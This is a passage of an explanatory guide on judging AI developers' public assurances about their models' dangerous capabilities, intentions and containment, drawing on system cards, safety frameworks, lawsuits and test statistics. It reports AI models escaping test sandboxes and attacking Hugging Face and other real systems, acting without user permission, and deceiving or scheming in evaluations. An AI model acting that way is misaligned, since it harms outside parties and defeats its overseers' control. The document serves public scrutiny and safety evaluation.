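# How to weigh an AI developer's repeated assurances about what its models can do and intend

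## What developers tell the public about their models

AI developers often make public statements about the dangers of their own products. A developer may say that a new model lacks the skill to help anyone build a biological weapon, that a model which broke into another company's computers had no hostile aim, or that its experimental systems run behind secure barriers. An assurance is a public statement, including a denial, that a developer makes to reduce concern about a model. The same few companies issue assurances with each new model, and journalists, regulators, customers and other outsiders have to decide how far to believe a claim they have already heard several times in nearly the same words.

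### Frontier models, system cards and safety policies

Most of these assurances concern frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. The Brazilian magazine Exame defines frontier models as systems among the most advanced of their generation (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). They learn patterns from very large amounts of text and other data, and can write prose, solve mathematical problems and program computers. Many also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools without a person approving each step.

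A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July with a family of three models, reports how often the models produced forbidden content, how well they withstood jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse), and how they performed on tests of biological, chemical and hacking skill. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, contributed some of the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, adds a section on the company's internal use of the models. Cards contain admissions as well as assurances. OpenAI wrote in July that GPT-5.6 was more prone than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, though it described the rates as low. The developer still chooses most of the tests and writes up the results itself.

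A safety policy sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

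Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and at Critical it requires them during development as well. Anthropic draws a similar line between CB-1, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel ones.

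Many assurances amount to a statement that a model is below a certain risk threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement, its category for models that speed up AI research. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached both levels, according to passages from the newer model's card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The November result does not make the July statement false, because that statement was about a different model, but it shows how soon such a statement can go out of date. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not reached, so a developer that follows the code can always name some level of danger above its model's.

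### Capability, intention and containment

A capability assurance is a developer's claim that a model cannot do something, or cannot do it well enough to be dangerous. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote of the model's hacking skills, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities."

An intention assurance is a developer's statement about a model's aims or motives. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report described their actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". On this account, the models' goal was to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

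A containment assurance is a claim about the barriers that confine a model or stop people from misusing it. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote, "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment," in the same post in which it described how its models had reached Hugging Face's servers. Containment assurances also include claims about safeguards in released products. For example, OpenAI said that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models.

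Claims about a model's abilities, motives and containment need different evidence. Testers can set a model a task and watch it fail, which gives at least some support to a claim that the model lacks an ability. Nobody can observe a motive in that way. Containment depends on software, settings and staff, so it can fail even if the model doesn't change.

Developers also combine claims about capability, intention and containment. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not want) that it does not know about is "very unlikely", and that most of the catastrophic harms it considered would probably be mitigated. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, its motives and the barriers around it matter less. Once it crosses a capability threshold,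 the public has to rely on claims about intention and containment. For example, OpenAI placed its GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity and said, in a passage that thezvi reproduces, that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

### Who speaks, and what outsiders can see

An assurance in a system card usually comes with test results and qualifications. Chief executives speak more freely. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early in 2026 that his company had "basically" built AGI (artificial general intelligence), and later explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" (Transformer, *Going in blind*). Chief executives also announce decisions that an observer can check. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general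 release of new advanced models in an essay on 30 November.

Spokespeople answer reporters, often on the day of bad news, and tend to talk more about the company's conduct than about the model. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* quoted OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying, "We take misalignment seriously." He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

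Lawyers write legal filings to win cases, and an opponent's filing may report a developer's assurance secondhand. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "assured the public" that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. This is the state's account of what OpenAI said, so anyone judging the assurance needs the original statement.

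Outsiders can seldom check these speakers' claims, because the developer holds the model, the test records and the logs. Often they cannot even use the model. OpenAI attributed much of the Hugging Face attack to an internal research model. In November, according to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that their next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never be released to the public. Even when a model is released, ordinary users get the version with safeguards on, whereas OpenAI measures maximal hacking ability with the production safeguards off.

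Even Hugging Face, the company attacked, had to ask for evidence about what happened. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly called on OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the records of what they had done, according to The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026). AI firms have also often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

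Most observers work only from what the developer publishes, but there are exceptions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the organisation studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together with nonpublic information about how the companies use them. METR called this access "unprecedented". One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities.

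### Whether a statement is true and whether the developer believes it

People often confuse whether an assurance is true with whether the developer believes it. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer believes it** | An honest and accurate report | An honest mistake |
| **The developer does not believe it** | An attempted lie that happens to be accurate | A lie |

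A company could easily try to lie about a model and say something true by accident. Its staff might suspect that the model is dangerous, the company might deny it, and later tests might show that the staff were wrong.

An assurance is sincere if the developer believes it and would not make it otherwise. A strategic assurance is made for its effect on the audience, and the developer would make it whether or not it was true, even if its tests had come out badly. A strategic assurance can therefore be true, and the developer may even believe it.

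Honest mistakes deserve the most attention because nothing in the speaker's manner or character reveals them. Anthropic probably held the kind of mistaken belief that leads to one. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests should have run in isolated, fictional environments. If someone at Anthropic had told the public in early July that these tests could not reach real systems, the statement would have been false but probably sincere. Its sincerity would be uncertain because the evidence about what Anthropic's staff believed comes from Anthropic.

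A developer can also honestly believe a claim on thin evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 came close to a threshold for automating AI research in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees, who judged that the model probably fell short. Transformer reported that the company acknowledged its uncertainty. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed ways its conclusions could be wrong, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

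Disputes about whether a developer's assurance is true tend to become disputes about whether the developer believes it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed an AI research threshold, under a heading that accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. He relies on METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Two months earlier, in the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had used a sustained doubling as its yardstick. METR's central figure is just below 2 and its upper figure is well above it, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the model met that standard. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic could be confident, but the charge of gaslighting needs evidence that the company did not believe its own conclusion.

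California's complaint is ambiguous in the same way. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. A company could sincerely tell the public that its tests were under control only if it had missed such signs. It is also hard to say what a company believes, because the engineer who reads the logs, the executive who approves a release and the spokesperson who answers reporters may each know different things.

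### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

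The prior odds are the observer's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a new model can and cannot carry out a certain cyberattack, and the developer then announces that it cannot. If this developer would make that announcement in 90% of cases where the model lacks the ability and in 30% of cases where the model has it, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying even odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1 that the announcement is true, or a probability of 75%.

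The 30% in this example could have more than one cause. An honest developer's tests might miss the ability three times in ten, or a developer with excellent tests might conceal three bad results in ten. The observer arrives at 75% either way, although better tests would help only with the honest developer. If the assurance is wholly strategic, the developer makes it just as often when it is false as when it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the observer stays at 50%, because the assurance is evidence neither for nor against the claim. This is the usual worry about cheap talk, a statement that takes no effort to make and carries no penalty if it proves false.

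In real cases, an observer has to estimate these numbers. The observer first establishes exactly what the statement claims, then asks whether tests could support a claim about capability and whether anyone could know what the model intends. Next, the observer considers what repetition adds, what the developer gains by the statement and would lose if it proved false, and how its earlier assurances turned out. The observer then interprets any corrections and retractions, and looks for evidence that a sincere developer would be more likely to produce than a strategic one.

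## Establish exactly what the statement claims

An observer can assign a probability only to a claim that is definitely true or false. "Our new model is safe" is too vague for that, because two people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is safe. Before judging an assurance, the observer should rewrite it as a claim that a specific finding would refute.

### Details to pin down

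The first thing to establish is which model and version the statement covers, since a developer may test one version and sell another. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including some without safety training. It counted scores from all of them in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, so that assessment covers more than the released product. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model from February 2026, reports that outside experts attacked one of the model's safeguards on earlier models. OpenAI thought the newer model could change some of their results, but probably not by much.

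The observer also needs a definition of the ability or harm, preferably the developer's own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, defines "severe harm" as starting at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. If a spokesperson says that a model poses no serious risk, it is worth asking which scale they mean.

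What a model appears able to do can depend heavily on the test conditions. On one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance when staff gave it an experimental scaffold, which is software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. None of the employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future scaffolds, but some thought it might already come close with a sufficiently powerful one. Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. If a developer required success in every trial, the same runs could make the model look much weaker.

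Developers edit their documents after publishing them, so the date of a version matters. Anthropic changed the Opus 4.6 card on four dates in the month after release. On 10 February it changed a promise to write risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to cover "all future frontier models" instead. Anthropic said this restored the wording of its original commitment. Anyone who relies on a card should save a copy.

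The rewritten claim should also include how confident the developer is, since "it cannot" and "we think it probably cannot" are different claims. It should end with an example of a finding that would prove it false. If the developer would not accept any finding as a refutation, the public learns nothing about the model from the statement.

### Rewriting one assurance

In February 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI defines long-range autonomy in its framework, so the term is less vague than it sounds, and the card supplies most of the other details.

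| Detail | What the assurance comes to |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5.3-Codex, as released on 5 February 2026 |
| Ability | Carrying out a long enough series of actions to complete a serious cyberattack without human direction |
| Conditions | OpenAI's own test software, which helps the model keep working on long tasks |
| Date | What OpenAI knew in early February 2026 |
| Confidence | Moderate at best: OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts |
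| Refuting finding | A run in which the model completes such an attack with no human direction |

The testable version is "As of February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, running in OpenAI's test software, cannot complete a serious cyberattack without human direction." This is a stronger claim than the spokesperson made, because a model may have an ability it hasn't demonstrated if nobody has tested for it properly. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

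The card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. OpenAI's staff saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, but the center's experts were using the model, so this did not test whether it could work undirected. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. On this evidence, OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the model had long-range autonomy, but could not confidently say that it lacked it.

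### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's defence against an accusation of lawbreaking depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The model was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards for such models include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by the company's own staff. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken California's Senate Bill 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nolan reported that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

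Both sides read the same table in the Preparedness Framework. One column describes the risks from a High cyber model, and the next lists the safeguards. The risk column contains a warning that models able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

Critics read the safeguards column as containing the whole obligation. OpenAI wrote other conditions into that column, such as requiring safeguards against misuse only "for external deployment", so it could have added one about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

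OpenAI reads the two columns together. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for a risk described beside it. If a misaligned model is dangerous only when it can also act alone for long periods, a model without that ability does not need the safeguard. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and said it had always meant the narrower rule.

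The critics' reading fits the table better, but OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to get out of trouble. In April 2025, when no release depended on the answer, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards and that the role of long-range autonomy was unclear. The post also counts against OpenAI, because an outsider had spotted the problem ten months before the company addressed it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

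OpenAI's reading does not settle the matter, because it shifts the question to whether the model had long-range autonomy. In the card, OpenAI treated its uncertainty about hacking and its uncertainty about autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out. It also had no evidence "yet" of long-range autonomy, and no robust way to test for it, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the extra safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the model had passed its warning thresholds for hacking, whereas its indirect tests for autonomy had produced no such warning. Even so, if OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have had to explain why it could rule out long-range autonomy.

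OpenAI could not rely on its existing monitoring either, because it reviewed the model's internal activity only after the fact and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal use. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI's own card is strong evidence that the company did not meet it.

A similar dispute began in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several experts believed the models had reached Critical. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified strong enough safeguards. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the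 models met this standard on a plain reading, but he granted that "all severity levels" left room for dispute because the attack may not have involved the most severe kind of flaw.

However, a model also reaches Critical under OpenAI's definition if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, regardless of how severe the flaws are. The argument would be about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was novel. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether its models had met the standard. Johnston also said that the models in the July attack clearly had long-range autonomy. That undercuts using the February defence for those models, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability.

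These disputes show how little a developer may be claiming when it says it has followed its framework. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) titled their analysis of OpenAI's policy *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

### Common phrases and what they leave open

Developers use a small set of carefully worded phrases. Most of them are literally true in many situations, including some that a worried reader would want to know about.

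| Phrase | What the developer asserts | What it leaves open | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence that" | It has found nothing that supports the concern | How hard it looked, and whether its tests would have revealed the danger | A result or report pointing to the danger that it already had |
| "Cannot rule out" | Its evidence is compatible with the danger | How likely the danger is, and what the developer will do about it | Proof that it already had evidence settling the question |
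| "Does not reach the threshold" | The model falls below a level that the developer has defined | How far below, and whether the definition covers the harm the reader fears | A demonstration of the ability as defined |
| "To our knowledge" | The speaker knows of no exception | Whether anyone checked, and whether "our" means the press office or the whole company | Proof that someone included in "our" knew of an exception |
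| "Identified to date" | It has found this many cases so far | Cases that it has missed, and how much of the record it searched | A case that it had already found and left out |
| "Minimal real-world impact" | Little harm occurred outside the test | Who measured the harm, what they counted, and how much worse it could have been | Losses above a stated limit, if the developer gives one |
| "Low risk" | The danger is below some level | The level, the period, the number of uses and the comparison | A rate of harm above a stated level, if the developer gives one |

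Some of these phrases are hard to refute because they describe the developer's knowledge rather than the model. If a company writes that it has identified three incidents to date and later finds ten more, the original sentence is still true. Statements by a developer's opponents need the same caution. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" when he sued OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). "Known" doesn't specify who identified the incidents, how serious they were or how many more there may be.

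When a developer says it found "no evidence" of a problem, the value of that statement depends on how well it searched. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Opus 4.6. The adjectives narrow the claim, which could be true even if the model sometimes misbehaved without pursuing a consistent aim. Anthropic did report that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking the user's permission. It also disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it, which could in principle let a misaligned model interfere with its own evaluation. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk, but a reader who saw only "no evidence" would not know that Anthropic had considered it.

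A claim that a model's rate of deception is "low" needs a number. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI added in the model's system card that "low" does not mean "zero". If a model deceived its users in one task out of 10,000, many people would call the rate low, but it would still deceive them about 100 times in a million tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm those deceptions could cause.

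### Changes of wording between editions

Developers publish similar documents for each new model, so an observer can compare them line by line. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* described that model as "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but below High. The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* repeated the sentence. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI dropped the sentence and wrote that it "cannot rule out" High.

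The test results explain the change. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of OpenAI's 15 simulated-network scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. It was also the first model to meet the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking evaluations. OpenAI kept the sentence while the scores were roughly level and replaced it when they rose, as one would expect if it was reporting its results honestly.

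Different speakers at one company may describe the same result with different degrees of confidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, posting on X, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote only that it was treating the model as High and lacked definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The card is the better text to quote because Altman's post made the danger sound more certain than the company's testers had concluded.

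Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day. Transformer reported that the phrase "we cannot rule out" was common in both companies' cards, but the companies reached different decisions. OpenAI treated a threshold as reached because it might have been. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 "does not cross" its next thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then repeated a warning from the Opus 4.5 card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

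A developer's response to its uncertainty can matter more than how it words that uncertainty. Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage, to the standard of the higher AI research threshold, so that it would not have to depend on a difficult judgement about whether the model had crossed that threshold. It published the report five days after the release. An observer who compared only the two developers' wording would miss this and might conclude that Anthropic was the less cautious.

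On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it as its first model at that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) appeared between the two statements, when OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. Headlines have little room for such qualifiers, so a reader should look up the developer's own words before deciding what it has admitted.

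The meaning of an assurance can change even when its wording doesn't. OpenAI said in February that future versions of its framework would make the autonomy condition explicit, and in August, eWeek reported, it was preparing another version. If OpenAI adds that condition, "we complied with our framework" will be a weaker assurance than it was under the critics' reading of the 2025 text. To compare two assurances about a threshold, the observer needs the definition in force on each date.

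### Whether formulaic wording suggests insincerity

Research on company executives gives only weak support for judging honesty by word choice, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a phrase as dishonest because it recurs in card after card and sounds scripted. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina studied the quarterly calls in which chief executives and finance chiefs discuss their results with analysts. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts. They then built statistical models from kinds of words that earlier research had linked to deception, and tested the models on calls they had not used to build them.

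The models beat random guessing by 6 to 16% at detecting deception. Deceptive executives made more references to general knowledge and fewer to shareholder value, and deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer anxious ones. The effect is real but too small to prove that any particular person lied. The labels are also imperfect, because a lie that nobody exposed counts as truthful and an honest accounting error may count as deceptive. The executives were speaking live, whereas a team drafts and revises a system card, so the same cues may not appear there.

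As an invented example, suppose a verbal cue appeared in 60% of deceptive assurances and 40% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of deception would be 60/40, or 1.5. An observer who thought an assurance had a 10% chance of being deceptive would raise that to about 14% after noticing the cue, so a cue of this strength should barely change anyone's mind.

Formulaic wording also has innocent explanations. Senate Bill 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework, so a company's lawyers have good reason to approve one wording and reuse it. Consistency also helps readers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card largely keeps the test descriptions from the Opus 4.5 card, which makes the results easier to compare. If OpenAI had reworded its cyber sentence for every model, the change in February 2026 would have been much harder to notice.

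Sincere and strategic developers can both have reasons to use the same stock wording. Continuing to use it becomes suspicious if the developer's own test results have changed enough to make it misleading.

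## Ask whether tests could support a claim about capability

A developer can honestly say that a model lacks an ability and still be wrong, because a model can fail a test for other reasons. The testers may have set the wrong task, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon. Once an observer has turned the assurance into a testable claim, the next step is to ask whether the developer's tests would have exposed the ability if the model had it.

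AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 review by Zach Stein-Perlman, examines the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that the models often appeared to do well on the tests, yet the companies concluded that the models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining how that followed from the results.

### From test to assurance

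To base an assurance on tests, a developer chooses the tasks, tries to draw out the model's best performance (researchers call this elicitation), sets a pass mark and interprets the score. A mistake at any step can produce a false assurance that the developer believes.

Developers cannot test a catastrophe directly, so they choose tasks that stand in for it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. A model's score on such questions is weak evidence of whether it could guide someone through laboratory work, unless the developer explains the connection. When a system card lists scores without that explanation, the reader cannot tell whether the tasks were good stand-ins. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) asked Anthropic to state "why/how exactly" each test relates to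 a class of risks.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In February 2026, as Transformer reported, Claude Opus 4.6 "saturated" all of Anthropic's hacking tests, scoring so high that they could no longer track improvement. In September, on a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons for doubt, but simulated targets would weaken a reassuring score too, so an observer should check whether the developer discounts both kinds of result.

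Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, according to Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch. He did not think Meta's model was dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was true on his account, but its tests had not given Meta good reason to believe it. Similarly, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks where METR had got 0.51 from the same model, although Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

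Allowing a model several attempts at a task, as OpenAI does in its simulated networks, can raise its score a lot. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A good system card gives the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, so readers can judge how hard the developer tried.

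A test score is weak evidence that a model is below a capability threshold unless the developer says what score would cross it. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests in 2025, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of the High threshold, without saying what result would have put them over. In November 2026, thezvi raised the same problem about an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed with Anthropic that the model was below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

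A developer can also change the threshold for what counts as dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that Anthropic used to describe the CB-2 danger as a model that significantly helps attackers, but now describes it as one that can replace scarce human experts. He objects that the new threshold is harder to reach, and that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Anthropic's reason is that the scarcity of expert talent is what limits the development of novel weapons. If that is wrong, a model could stay below the new threshold and still be dangerous.

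Finally, the developer has to interpret the score, often by comparing models. In June 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, because Sonnet 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This inference is reasonable if Anthropic was right that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. A year earlier, Anthropic had repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable in biology than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might be dangerous. That comparison could not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because Sonnet 4 could be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

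None of the three companies appears to have answered Stein-Perlman's review directly. A later post, *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had started saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and that safeguards would prevent misuse. This change fits his criticism that their tests had not ruled out the danger, but it could also reflect the stronger models the companies had released in the meantime.

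### Confidence in a chain of claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One type, the inability argument, concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small part of an inability argument about hacking. It calculates that a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each of that part's seven components to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

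If the components of an argument are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, their probabilities multiply. Seven components at 99.3% each give 0.993⁷, or about 95%. At 95% each, they give 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion can improve on this, since the others can still support it if one fails. But a developer whose argument has many necessary steps can feel sure of every step and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

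### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers give a model *n* attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

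After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the trials are also compatible with a rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 successes in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such experiments would produce 300 clean trials in a row. It isn't the probability that this particular model is safe, which also depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

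The formula works only if the trials are independent. Testers who run each of 30 tasks ten times have 300 results. If the model always fails a task it has failed once, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

The trials must also represent real use. Testers might try 300 ordinary requests and fail every time, while an attacker searches for the one unusual wording that works and then uses it repeatedly. The 300 failures put no limit on the attacker's success rate, because the attacker doesn't choose requests the way the testers did.

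*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use as the test rate minus the real rate. In one example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims the rate in real use is no higher than 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. Running more of the same tests would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

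Tests can still support some claims despite this problem. One genuine success proves that a model can do something under the test conditions, however unusual they are. A test can also support an upper limit if it makes the dangerous behaviour more likely than real use would. Failures are therefore stronger evidence of a limit when the testers have removed the model's safeguards and given it good tools and plenty of time.

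### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Even a careful experiment can leave much unresolved, as a biology study shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off.

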